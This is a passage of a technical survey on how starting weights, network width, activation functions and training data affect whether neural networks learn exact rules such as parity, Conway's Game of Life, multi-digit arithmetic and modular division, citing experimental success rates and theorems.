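Bell-curve starting weights, by contrast, make the same network fail. To explain why, Abbe and colleagues compare the gradient for the true answers with the gradient for answers chosen by coin flip. They define the gradient alignment of a target function f as

GAL_f = E_θ ‖Γ_f(θ) − Γ_r(θ)‖²

Here θ is the list of starting weights, and E_θ is the average over random draws of θ. Γ_f(θ) is the gradient of the loss, averaged over all inputs, when the labels are correct. Γ_r(θ) is the same average when each label is a coin flip. The double bars give the length of the difference between the two gradients.

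If this number is tiny, the first step on parity is almost the same as a step on meaningless labels. A tiny difference might still add up over many steps, or a precise enough computer might amplify it. The theorem excludes this by assuming that every step includes random noise of size τ, which stands for limited precision. If the alignment is at most ε at the start, and also after the random drift that this noise causes, then after T steps

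accuracy ≤ ½ + T√ε / (2τ)

For example, with ε = 10⁻²⁰, τ = 0.01 and a million steps, the accuracy is at most 50.5%. The proof compares the real run with a run on coin-flip labels, which carry no information about the target. The noise hides the differences between the two runs, so their final weights have nearly the same distribution.

For bell-curve weights and large parities, ε shrinks exponentially as d grows. More steps don't help unless their number also grows exponentially. This happens because bell-curve weights break the simple relation between a unit's sum and the parity. With weights of +1 and −1, the sum takes at most d + 1 values, and all inputs that share a value have the same parity. Bell-curve weights spread the sums out, so inputs with odd and even parity lie closely mixed at almost every value, and their effects on the gradient nearly cancel.

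### Proved, expected and open

The theorems leave a gap between small and large noise. The table measures noise relative to weights of +1 and −1.

| Starting hidden weights | Full parity | Other large parities |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | Succeeds (proved) | Succeeds if the parity omits only a fixed number of bits (proved) |
| +1 or −1, with noise up to order 1/d | Succeeds (proved) | Claimed without a formal proof |
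| +1 or −1, with noise between order 1/d and a constant σ₀ | Open | Open |
| +1 or −1, with noise above σ₀ | Fails (proved) | Expected to fail |
| Bell curve around zero | Fails (proved) | Fails if the parity covers at least half the bits (proved) |

According to the published abstract, the tolerance for small noise extends to parities that omit a few bits, but the theorem covers only the full parity. The preprint (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) also limits the claim to the full parity. For large noise, the researchers write in one passage of the published paper that they "expect" failure, but a later theorem proves it for the full parity. That theorem shows that a suitable σ₀ exists but doesn't give its value.

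The proofs of failure apply to two-layer ReLU networks trained on the exact average gradient plus noise, with the correlation loss −y·ŷ, where y is the right answer and ŷ is the network's output. For the hinge loss and for deeper networks, the evidence is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 50-bit parity, using seven seeds per setting. Accuracy fell as the noise level σ increased, but the networks still learned somewhat at σ = 0.1 and 0.2. At 100, 150 and 200 bits, they did not learn at those noise levels.

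Learning also failed when a fifth of the starting weights were set to zero, or when the starting weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2. But when the parity depended on only three or five of the 50 bits, the choice among +1/−1, noisy and bell-curve starts made no significant difference. The main difficulty in those tasks is finding which bits matter.

### Recovering a single neuron

Parity training from bell-curve weights fails because the gradients contain almost no information about the rule. Training can also fail after fitting the data, if the data allow several functions. Zhao, Bai and Zhang (2024), in *Disentangle Sample Size and Initialization Effect on Perfect Generalization for Single-Neuron Target*, studied a case small enough to separate the effects of the starting weights and the number of examples. The target is the curve tanh(x + 1), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function.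 The network adds up two units of the same kind:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ tanh(w₂x + b₂)

A network with two units can match the target exactly in two ways. Either both units take the target's shape and share the output, or one unit produces all of the output and the other contributes nothing.

Smaller starting weights led to lower error on new inputs. The researchers tried 100 seeds at each scale, and the benefit was clearest with three or four training examples. When the weights are close to zero, both units first grow in the same direction, which the data determine. Their relative sizes depend on one number for each unit,

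Cᵢ = aᵢ‖γ‖ + wᵢ·γ

where wᵢ now includes the bias, and γ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its target output. The ratio of C₁ to C₂ then almost completely determines where training ends.

The next experiment used extremely small starting weights, at a scale of 10⁻²⁰, and an error below 10⁻⁸ counted as perfect recovery. Training never succeeded with two examples. With three, it succeeded only if the two C values were equal in size or one of them was zero. In those cases, the network behaves like a single unit with three weights, which three examples can determine. A random draw has zero probability of producing either case exactly, so the success rate is zero even though suitable starting weights exist.

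With four examples, random starts sometimes succeeded, though for some sets of four none did. With five, every small start succeeded for some sets but not for others. With six, which is also the number of weights in the network, every small start succeeded, because any setting of the weights that fits six examples computes the target.

These successful starts were all close to zero rather than to a solution. In a separate experiment with six examples and 400 seeds, the ratio of the C values affected only which correct solution training reached. Both units contributed to the solution when the ratio's absolute value was between about 0.74 and 1.35, and only one did outside that range. The problem is easy because it has only two units and one input, so the result shows that perfect recovery from random starts is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

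### What a narrow basin can establish

A correct network has many equivalent copies, but they do not necessarily make up for a narrow basin around each one. The 32 inputs of Nye and Saxe's parity tree can be paired up in about 10²⁶ ways. With the gates drawn earlier, reordering the hidden units gives each of those trees about 10⁷⁴ equivalent weight settings, for a total of roughly 10¹⁰⁰ correct settings of the same type. But suppose that each of the 2,046 weights had to start within a range that a random draw hits half the time. One basin would then contain about one start in 10⁶¹⁶, and all the copies together about one in 10⁵¹⁵. Real basins have more complicated shapes, but a sufficiently narrow one is still evidence that random starts rarely reach any solution of that type.

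Nye and Saxe's result is not evidence about other types of solution. A network with the same layers could also compute 32-bit parity by counting. Its 32 first-layer units would detect "at least one 1", "at least two 1s" and so on, and a unit in the next layer would add their outputs with alternating signs. Nye and Saxe did not measure the basin around that solution. The two-layer networks of Abbe and colleagues contain another kind, with around a million hidden units for 32 bits if the d⁴ estimate is taken literally. Springer and Kenyon's test on the Game of Life has the same limit, because it starts training from a correct network after flipping the signs of some weights.

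Nye and Saxe's parity runs from ordinary random starting weights also failed, so their negative conclusion does not depend on the basin alone. It applies only to their networks and their way of drawing the starting weights. Training from weights of +1 and −1 succeeded, which shows how much the choice of starting weights can matter.

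## How often does training learn the Game of Life?

Conway's Game of Life gives clearer evidence than the parity trees, because Springer and Kenyon counted successes over many random starts. The rule is short, and a network with only 25 weights can compute it, but that network rarely learned it in their experiments. Later researchers kept the network about as small but changed other parts of the set-up, and training then almost always succeeded.

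### The rule and a network that computes it

Each cell has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes to life at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive. In all other cases the cell is dead at the next step.

The network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights to the three-by-three block around every cell. Its first layer has two units, each with nine weights and a bias. The second layer has one unit, which combines their outputs using two weights and a bias. All three units use ReLU. A final sigmoid unit with one weight and one bias produces the output, and a value above 0.5 counts as alive. The network has 25 weights in total, including biases.

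Springer and Kenyon set such a network by hand to show that it can compute the rule. Let n be the number of live neighbours, and let c be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if it is dead. The network is correct with these values:

a = ReLU(n + 0.1c − 3)

b = ReLU(n + c − 2)

u = ReLU(b − 10a)

output = σ(20u − 10)

Unit b is positive when the block contains at least three live cells, the minimum for the centre cell to be alive at the next step. Unit a detects overcrowding, and its weight of −10 means it outweighs b.

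| Cell | a | b | u | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead, three live neighbours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99995 | Alive |
| Dead, four live neighbours | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.00005 | Dead |
| Live, two live neighbours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99995 | Alive |
| Live, four live neighbours | 1.1 | 3 | 0 | 0.00005 | Dead |

In the second row, b − 10a is −8, which ReLU turns into zero. In the fourth it is also −8.

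### Sixty-four runs at each size

Springer and Kenyon paired each of their million random boards with the board that follows it after a fixed number of steps, and trained 64 networks of each size. They counted only perfect networks as successes because, as Springer told TechTalks in *Why neural networks struggle with the Game of Life* (2020), a network that fails even once has not learned the rules. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reports that LifeGPT, a transformer, predicted 109 of 110 new boards perfectly, so by Springer's standard it has not learned the rules.

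For predictions several steps ahead, the minimal network has 23 weights per step plus two in the final unit. Springer and Kenyon also trained networks with several times as many units in each layer.

| Steps ahead | Success of the minimal network | Size at which over half the runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.7% | 3 times minimal |
| Two | 0% | 4 times minimal |
| Three or more | 0% | Not reached, even at 24 times minimal |

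"It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life" attributes larger networks' greater success to the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, the idea that a large network succeeds because some small part of it happened to start with weights from which it could learn the task.

The tasks with more steps are harder because the network never receives the boards in between and because the number of patterns that matter grows very quickly. A cell's state after two steps depends on a block of 25 cells, which has about 34 million patterns. After three steps it depends on 49 cells and about 560 trillion patterns, far more than a million boards can contain. A network could then fit all its training data and still be wrong about a rare pattern, which cannot happen in the one-step task.

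### What a flipped sign does

Springer and Kenyon also tested how much success depends on the exact weights. They took the starting weights of a run that had succeeded, flipped the sign of one weight, and trained again. About 20% of 128 such runs failed. When they instead flipped one sign in a finished solution and retrained it, about 90% of 128 runs failed.

Training the minimal network from fresh random weights fails about 95% of the time, so starting weights that have worked once are still much better than random ones after a flip. This makes the first result less alarming than it may seem.

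Flipping a weight's sign moves the weight by twice its size, so it is not always the "tiny" change that the paper's abstract describes. The second result may therefore make solutions seem more fragile than they are. In the hand-built network above, flipping the sign of the 0.1 weight moves it by only 0.2, and the network stays correct on all 512 patterns. Flipping the sign of the −10 weight moves it by 20. The overcrowding unit then brings cells to life instead of killing them, and the network is wrong on all 326 patterns with four or more live neighbours.

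Springer and Kenyon found that adding small uniform noise to the finished weights did little harm. So their solutions tolerated small changes but often failed to recover from a large one. The size of a typical flip is unclear because the paper's statistics on the weights are garbled. It gives a negative standard deviation (−2.17), which is impossible, and a figure caption contradicts the text on whether the finished weights are small.

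Ahmed and Davis repeated the test with several activation functions. They had too few successful minimal ReLU networks, so they used ReLU networks of twice the minimal width. These failed more often as the number of flips rose from zero to eight. Minimal networks with the smooth function SiLU had the most trouble recovering from flips, although nearly all of them had learned the rule from fresh random starts.

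### Boards with more births and survivals

The training boards also affect the success rate. In Springer and Kenyon's experiments, 14% of minimal networks succeeded when 35% of the cells on the training boards were alive, about three times the rate in their main experiment.

A possible reason is that such boards contain more examples of cells that will be alive. If each cell is alive with probability d, the rule gives the chance that a cell is alive one step later as

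28d³(1 − d)⁵(3 − d)

If each cell starts alive with probability d, the chance that a cell is alive after one step is highest, at 37%, when d is about 0.36. At d = 0.5 it is 27%, so a network that always predicts "dead" is right 73% of the time.

Ahmed and Davis could neither confirm nor refute an exact optimum density of live cells. In 16 runs at each density, their double-width ReLU networks did best at 40% and 60% live cells, with five runs succeeding at each. At 95%, networks failed with every activation function they tried. At that density, almost every cell dies of overcrowding, and most batches of eight boards had no live cells after the step.

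### Similar networks, very different success rates

In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) trained a slightly smaller network with 23 weights, without the final sigmoid unit. They generated a new random board at each training step, with 38% of cells alive on average, and ran each configuration 100 times. A run counted as a success if the network correctly predicted every cell of 100 test boards, a total of a million cells. If those boards had the same density, even the rarest pattern, a block of nine live cells, would appear about 165 times, so a network that hasn't learned the rule is very unlikely to pass.

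The table compares their results with the other counts for small one-step networks on random boards. PReLU multiplies negative sums by an adjustable slope, whereas ReLU replaces them with zero. The polynomial function is w₀ + w₁x + w₂x², and training adjusts its three coefficients separately for each unit.

| Source | Activation function | Trainable weights | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Kenyon | ReLU | 25 | 3 of 64 |
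| Ahmed and Davis | ReLU | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | ReLU | 23 | 24 of 100 |
| Ahmed and Davis | Tanh | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | Tanh, then ReLU | 23 | 89 of 100 |
| Ahmed and Davis | PReLU | 28 | 124 of 128 |
| Ahmed and Davis | Polynomial | 34 | 128 of 128 |

Bibin and Dereventsov's figures are for Adam. With ReLU, the other nine optimisers succeeded in 3% to 23% of runs. They chose the best of seven learning rates for each optimiser using the same random boards as in the final count, which probably makes their success rates slightly too high. Even so, the Wilson interval for 24 successes in 100 runs is 17% to 33%, well above Springer and Kenyon's. Their more favourable density of live cells may explain part of the difference.

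The two results for tanh differ by more than chance could explain. Bibin and Dereventsov used tanh only in the first layer, and their best learning rate for it was 0.03, thirty times the rate that Ahmed and Davis used throughout. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. But failure in all 16 runs at a single learning rate is weak evidence that a network cannot learn a rule.

ReLU has a particular weakness in such a small design because the second layer has only one unit. If that unit's weighted sum is negative on every pattern, it always outputs zero, so the gradients for all earlier weights are zero and only the final bias can still change. A nonzero slope for negative sums prevents this. When Ahmed and Davis fixed that slope at 0.25, 59% of 128 runs succeeded. Zero slopes cannot be the only reason runs fail, however, because the sigmoid and tanh never have a slope of exactly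 zero, and neither succeeded in any of their 16 runs.

The success of the polynomial is easier to understand, because the rule itself has the shape of a parabola. Count each live neighbour as 1 and a live centre cell as one half, and call the total t. A cell is alive at the next step exactly when t is 2.5, 3 or 3.5. The expression

0.5 − (t − 3)²

is positive for those three values and negative for all the others. One unit that squares its input can therefore do the work of the two first-layer units in the hand-built network. In 16 runs with plain squaring as the activation function and only 25 weights, 15 succeeded.

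Ahmed and Davis argue from such results that the problem is a poor match between ReLU and the rule, and that larger networks are not the only remedy. A sceptic could object that they chose the polynomial knowing the rule, which a researcher with an unknown rule could not do. This objection applies less to PReLU, a standard variant of ReLU that does almost as well. When they trained only the first layer and the slopes, leaving the weights in later layers at their random starting values, all 128 PReLU runs succeeded, so their success did not depend on lucky starting values in those layers.

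### Recovering the rule from boards several steps apart

Elser (2020), in *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times*, pointed out that a program can learn the one-step rule without a neural network, by comparing two consecutive boards and recording what followed each pattern. By his estimate, a random board with a few thousand cells would be enough to cover all 512 patterns for Life.

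Elser also noted that Springer and Kenyon's networks have separate weights for each step. A network might predict two steps correctly without ever computing the one-step rule, in which case it would not reveal that rule.

Bibin and Dereventsov tried both designs for two steps. One used separate weights for each step (46 in all), and the other applied the same 23 weights twice. These were the success rates with Adam:

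| Two-step network | Random boards | One designed board |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, separate weights | 15% | 68% |
| Tanh, same weights twice | 44% | 81% |
| ReLU, separate weights | 2% | 2% |
| ReLU, same weights twice | 8% | 25% |

Sharing weights between the two steps raised the success rate in every case, even though it halved the number of weights. Sharing builds in the fact that both steps follow the same rule. But neither design learned three or more steps with any optimiser or learning rate tested.

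Instead of gradient descent, Elser's own method starts with guesses for the rule and the states at the unseen steps, and adjusts them to satisfy two constraints. Each cell's state must follow from cells at the previous step under some rule, and all cells must use the same rule and agree about the states they share. The program repeatedly computes the smallest changes that would satisfy each constraint, and combines them until both constraints hold at once.

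Elser tested this on one-dimensional automata, where each cell's next state depends on a few cells in a row. Given one 30-cell starting state and the state five time steps later, the method recovered a three-input rule in all 100 runs with a small step size. With the largest step size he tried, only 1% of runs succeeded in the same time. The method also worked for six-input rules, of which there are about 10¹⁹. He did not demonstrate it on Life, which has nine inputs.

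### Learning Life as a circuit

Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* that gradient descent can also produce an exact circuit for Life. Their network consists of two-input logic gates with fixed connections. Training chooses which of the 16 possible functions each gate computes.

Gradient descent works by small adjustments, so it cannot switch directly from AND to OR. During training, each gate therefore has a probability for each of the 16 possible functions, and its inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. For inputs a and b, for example, AND becomes a × b and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. The gate outputs the average of all 16 results, weighted by the probabilities, which training adjusts. After training, each gate keeps only its most probable function, which leaves an ordinary digital circuit.

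The finished circuit computed the rule perfectly. Miotti and colleagues count 3,199 gates, of which 336 did more than pass on one of their inputs. The circuit is much larger than the minimal network, with about 51,000 probabilities to adjust if each gate has 16. They don't report how many runs succeeded, so the result shows that training can find an exact solution in this design but not how often it does.

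The circuit was trained on all 512 patterns, so it never had to deal with a new one. Its correctness is easy to check, because a circuit that is right on those patterns is right on a board of any size. But the experiment tests only whether training can fit the rule, not whether it can extend the rule to unseen cases. The same limit applies to the one-step experiments on large numbers of random boards.

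### Fewer patterns in the training data

Bibin and Dereventsov's designed board comes closer to a test of unseen cases. They placed patterns they considered important on a single board of 64 × 64 cells and mirrored them horizontally and vertically, without trying to include all 512 possible 3 × 3 neighbourhoods. For one-step prediction with Adam, 96% of the tanh networks trained on this board predicted every random test board perfectly, compared with 89% of those trained on random boards. With ReLU the rates were 25% and 24%. The paper does not list the missing neighbourhoods, so it is unknown how many test cases were new.

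*The Geometry of Logic* describes a more severe restriction, in which a network called STRAT trained on ten pairs of 6 × 6 boards, along with shifted, rotated and mirrored copies. Averaged over ten seeds, STRAT predicted 88.7% of 757 new boards without an error, and a transformer trained for comparison predicted 80.5%. On 500 boards with fewer adjacent live cells than any training board, the averages fell to 79.3% and 69.1%. These figures are shares of boards rather than of training runs, but an average below 100% means that at least some of the networks had not learned the exact rule.

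## Does a larger network make success more likely?

The minimal ReLU network learned the Game of Life in 4.7% of runs, while a network with three times as many units in each layer learned it in more than half. One possible reason is that a wide network contains several small ones, and only one of them has to succeed. If each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m succeeds is

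1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 4.7% and m = 3, the formula gives 13%. Even if the minimal network's true success rate were 12.9%, the top of its 95% interval, the formula would give only 34%. Tripling the width therefore raises the chance of success by more than three independent draws of the minimal network would.

Recombination may account for part of the difference. In Springer and Kenyon's design, every second-layer unit receives the outputs of all first-layer units. A minimal network needs two first-layer units and one second-layer unit, and the tripled network has six and three, so it contains 15 × 3 = 45 minimal networks. If these were independent draws, at least one would succeed 89% of the time, but they share units, so they amount to fewer than 45 separate chances.

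Extra units also help when a second-layer unit always outputs zero, which stops the minimal network from learning. If each second-layer unit independently had a 50% chance of failing this way, three units would all fail in only 12.5% of runs.

### Lottery tickets

In 2018, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. They suggested that a large network contains a "winning ticket", a smaller network whose lucky starting weights let it match the large one when trained alone. To test this, researchers train the large network, delete its least important parts, reset what remains to its starting weights, and train it again. As a control, they also train the same small network from new random weights. If only the reset version learns well, its original starting weights were unusually good.

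Springer and Kenyon's evidence for winning tickets in Life is indirect, because it comes from network size and flipped signs. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), Edelman, Goel and colleagues tested for winning tickets directly on a parity task. The inputs had 50 bits, and the label was the parity of five of them. Each of the network's 100 hidden units started with nonzero weights on just two randomly chosen bits. After training, they kept the five units with the largest weights, reset them to their starting weights and trained them alone. This small network's error fell quickly, whereas most five-unit networks with new random weights did not improve in the same way.

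Luck can vary considerably in this design. A random pair of bits has a 19% chance of including at least one of the five relevant ones. About 19 of the 100 units should therefore start with at least one relevant bit, but a random group of five units should contain only about one that does.

Ahmed and Davis find it unsatisfying to explain success by scale, since their minimal Life networks nearly always succeeded with a suitable activation function. The two explanations are compatible, because a better activation function raises p while extra width raises the number of draws. When p is already high, extra width can help only a little. With the polynomial function and boards with 90% live cells, 12 of 16 minimal networks succeeded, compared with 9 of 16 at double width. At 35% live cells, 15 minimal networks and 11 double-width networks succeeded, again out of 16 each. Chance could explain both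 differences, but neither suggests that width helps.

### Width as a parallel search

Edelman and colleagues studied parity tasks like the one above in much more detail. They compared the problem to a light bulb with n switches, of which only k work. Flipping a working switch always turns the bulb on if it was off, or off if it was on, whatever the positions of the other switches. The task is to identify the working switches from examples of switch positions and the resulting state of the bulb.

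Twenty examples are usually enough to identify which three of 50 switches work. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is below 2%. Finding the right set is computationally difficult, because knowing one or two of the working switches does not help to predict the bulb. Computer scientists believe that no noise-tolerant method is much better than trying all the sets.

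For gradient descent, Edelman and colleagues prove a limit that combines four resources. For at least one choice of the k bits, the chance that training picks up any information about them is at most

2rT / (τ² · C(n, k))

Here r is the number of weights, T is the number of training steps, and C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. The gradient's precision is τ, which takes roughly 1/τ² examples to reach. The limit is therefore roughly proportional to weights × steps × examples. For n = 300 and k = 10, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ sets, so a network with a million weights, trained for 100,000 steps on 100,000 examples, has at most about a 1.4% chance of success. Doubling the weights, steps or examples raises this limit to 2.9%. The only other way to improve the odds is to run training again with a new seed.

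The proof uses the fact that a single gradient step is nearly unrelated to most of the possible parities. At least one parity therefore affects every step so little that small errors in the gradient can hide its effect. The theorem assumes the worst possible kind of error, so it gives an upper limit on the success rate and does not guarantee that doubling the width doubles that rate.

A second theorem shows how width can replace data. Suppose each hidden unit starts with a weight of 1 on s random bits and 0 on the rest. If a unit's s bits include all k relevant ones, gradient descent only has to find those k among s candidates instead of n. This reduces the number of examples needed from the order of nᵏ⁻¹ to the order of sᵏ⁻¹.

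When n = 100, k = 4 and each unit starts with 51 bits, about one unit in 16 is lucky. With 21 bits, only one in 655 is lucky, but a lucky unit then needs about one-fourteenth as many examples. A narrow network would probably contain none of these rarer units, while a network with thousands of units would contain several. For even k, Edelman and colleagues prove that gradient descent on a suitably wide network brings the expected loss below any chosen level in 99% of cases, given enough examples and steps.

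Width helps in this way only if training changes the hidden units substantially. If the weights stay close to their starting values, learning still takes on the order of nᵏ examples, however wide the network is.

The researchers checked these ideas in about 200,000 training runs, using inputs of 50 to 300 bits with three or four relevant ones. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 units and the dataset from 100 to a million examples, with 50 runs for most combinations. Greater width never clearly reduced the success rate. The few drops were small, such as from 98% to 96%, and at some dataset sizes the rate rose from 0% to 100% as the network grew. More data had a less regular effect. In some settings, success became common, then rare, then common again as the dataset grew, and the researchers do not explain why.

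A run counted as successful if its test error was 10% or less, so these rates may include networks that had not learned the exact rule. However, Edelman and colleagues report perfect generalisation from datasets far smaller than nᵏ.

### Extra units can learn noise

The parity labels were always correct. With noisy labels, surplus units can do harm, as Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, showed with teacher and student networks. The teacher had M hidden units and the student had L more. When the teacher's outputs were exact, the students' error approached zero despite the extra units. When the outputs contained noise with variance σ², and only the first layer of a sigmoid-type network was trained, the final error for a small learning rate η was

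(σ²η / 2π) · (L + M/√3)

If the teacher has four units, a student with eight ends with 2.7 times the error of a student with four. The extra units have nothing to learn from the teacher, so they only fit noise. But when training changed both layers, larger students had lower error. The results suggest that several student units then together reproduced one teacher unit and averaged out some of the noise.

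### An early count with the Neural GPU

In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) measured success rates for a network that processes a sequence by repeatedly applying the same small filters. They trained it on 13 tasks, such as binary addition and multiplication, with about 15 seeds per task. The test inputs were much longer than the training inputs, and an answer with a single wrong digit counted as an error.

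| Filters | Runs with under 1% error on training data | Runs with under 1% error on longer inputs | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 70% | 41% | 59% |
| 128 | 99% | 53% | 54% |
| 256 | 100% | 53% | 53% |

The larger networks succeeded more often on long inputs, apparently because more of them fitted their training data. Assuming that every run that passed the long test had also fitted its training data, the share of fitting runs that generalised (last column) did not rise with size, and nearly half of them still failed on longer inputs. The comparison is imperfect, because the additional runs that fitted at larger sizes may have come from harder tasks.

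Decimal multiplication shows the same limit. Without preparatory tasks, networks with 128 or 256 filters could not fit the training data. Networks with 512 filters could, but they failed on longer numbers. When Price and colleagues first trained the networks on multiplication in base 2 and then in base 4, networks of all three sizes learned decimal multiplication.

Even the successful runs had rarely learned the exact rule. Random numbers seldom require a digit to be carried through many places, because each extra place makes a carry ten times rarer in decimal addition. Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 seeds and recorded the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. That length was between seven and nine digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for about 5%, with a maximum of 112. The researchers estimated from this pattern that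 it would take 200 million runs to find a network that could carry through 1,000 digits.

### Seeds that fall into two groups

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in transformers and measured how it changes with model size. In their counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write out 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on 60, with 250 seeds at each size. In their addition task, which used 200 seeds at each size, the models wrote each answer starting from its last digit and received markers showing which digits belonged together.

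At many sizes, the scores on long inputs formed a high group and a low group, with few models in between. All-or-nothing marking could have created this gap, so the researchers also used a score that changes smoothly with the probability a model gives to each correct digit, and the two groups remained.

Success at counting depended sharply on depth. One-layer models of every width failed on the longer sequences, although all were nearly perfect at the trained lengths. With two layers and a width of 512, about 75% succeeded. The high-scoring group also appeared suddenly when models reached three layers or a width of two attention heads (the parts of each layer that combine information from different positions). The share of successful runs then grew gradually, but some models still failed at the largest sizes.

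Greater width did not always make success more likely. In four-layer counting models, the share of successful runs first fell and then rose as width increased from 64 to 1,024. The average score among successful runs rose throughout, so the wider models that learned to count were no worse at it. The researchers give no cause for the initial drop in successful runs. In sparse parity, by contrast, greater width helped steadily.

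### What an average hides

When outcomes fall into two groups, the apparent effect of network size depends on how researchers summarise the runs. Suppose a failed run scores 5%, a successful run scores 90%, and only the share of successful runs changes with size. The following figures are invented.

| Size | Successful runs | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
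| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 45% | 43.3% | 5% |
| 4 | 55% | 51.8% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 73.0% | 90% |

No model scores anywhere near 43%, so the gradual rise in the average does not mean that every model is slowly improving. Between sizes 3 and 4, the share of successful runs rises by only ten points, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%, which makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. The average would also seem to jump, from 13.5% to 73%, if a researcher tested only sizes 1 and 5.

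With one run per size, almost any pattern is possible. There is a 17% chance that the run at size 2 succeeds and the one at size 3 fails, which would make the larger network look worse. Zhao and colleagues found both smooth and abrupt curves in their data, depending on which seed they followed from size to size.

The same problem affects recent experiments outside arithmetic. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes neural networks that stand in for part of a physical simulation. On a single seed, doubling the width from 256 to 512 units looked clearly harmful. Over five seeds, the simulation ran for a median of 22 steps before failing with the wider network and 21 with the original, a difference well within chance.

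*Learning and Generating Time Trajectories of Multidimensional Stochastic Processes* (2026) trained networks to generate random time series with given statistical properties. On the harder of two targets, 2 of 10 runs succeeded at width 30, 6 of 10 at width 50, 18 of 20 at width 75 and 8 of 10 at width 110. The Wilson intervals for widths 30 and 75, 6% to 51% and 70% to 97%, do not overlap, so width probably helped at first. With so few runs, the later drop from 90% to 80% is weak evidence of a real decline. Success meant only that an error measure stayed below a fairly generous limit.

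Training can also fail on ordinary text. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of one language model that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Five runs ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, where lower perplexity means better text prediction, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Three failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 14% to 69%.

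Larger language models may depend less on the random seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. This doesn't show that larger models are more likely to generalise perfectly, because models can agree with one another and still be wrong.

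### Extra chances need something to select the winner

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ assumes that the whole network comes to rely on the part that succeeded. In the one-step Life task, the training loss ensures this, because only the correct rule fits the boards. Wrong rules also fit Blazek and Lin's stripes and maps, so minimising the loss does not favour a subnetwork that would classify boxes correctly. This may be why they found no perfect network at up to twice the original width.

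Adding units to the earlier two-weight network does not make success more likely. Its two inputs always agree in the training data, and the rule is to follow the first. Suppose the network has m units, each with one weight for each input, and adds up their outputs. Every training step still changes all the weights by the same amount, so the first input's total weight minus the second's never changes. With random starting weights centred on zero, this difference is positive in half of all runs, so the success rate is 50% for any number of units.

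Sparse parity is a less clear-cut case. A few hundred examples cover almost none of the possible inputs, and a network could memorise them. But the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, and the relevant bits determine the answer in both. A unit that detects those bits can lower the loss on all the examples at once, which probably gives it an advantage over units that memorise them one by one.

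Larger addition models succeeded more often, even though short sums do not strictly determine the answers to longer ones either. The design of the model and its input may supply the missing information. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and the markers show which digits to add, so a procedure that works for 35 digits has a good chance of working for 40. Blazek and Lin's gradient-trained networks had no comparable help in generalising from stripes to boxes.

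Adding layers also did not make up for a lack of varied training data in *Facts in Stats* (2025), where transformers learned facts from sequences and then had to recall them in unfamiliar contexts. When the training contexts were extremely uniform, models with one, four and ten layers all failed at this, although the deeper models learned faster.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment on English questions distinguishes learning a rule from learning the correct one. Their models turned statements into questions, and every training example of this fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while the other moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training data also contained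 sentences that the models only had to copy, and these could make one rule or the other easier to learn.

When 90% of the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70% on questions that distinguish it from the wrong rule, so most of them followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to follow the wrong rule consistently. Even when all the copied sentences favoured the correct rule, some seeds still led to the wrong one.

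## Does training for longer turn memorising into the rule?

Some of Zhao and colleagues' largest models learned the wrong rule for English questions, and Blazek and Lin's noisier networks never regained a perfect score, however many epochs they trained for. On other tasks, a network that has only memorised its training data learns the rule if training continues. Researchers call this grokking. Test accuracy rises suddenly, long after training accuracy has become perfect. Grokking is the best evidence that gradient descent can move from a memorising solution to a correct one without new data.

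### A division table with half its entries missing

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described the effect in small transformers trained to fill the gaps in a table. Their main example is division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 96 + 2 = 1 modulo 97, and x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on a random half of them. It received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its size or order.

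Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only after close to a million steps. A researcher who stopped at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

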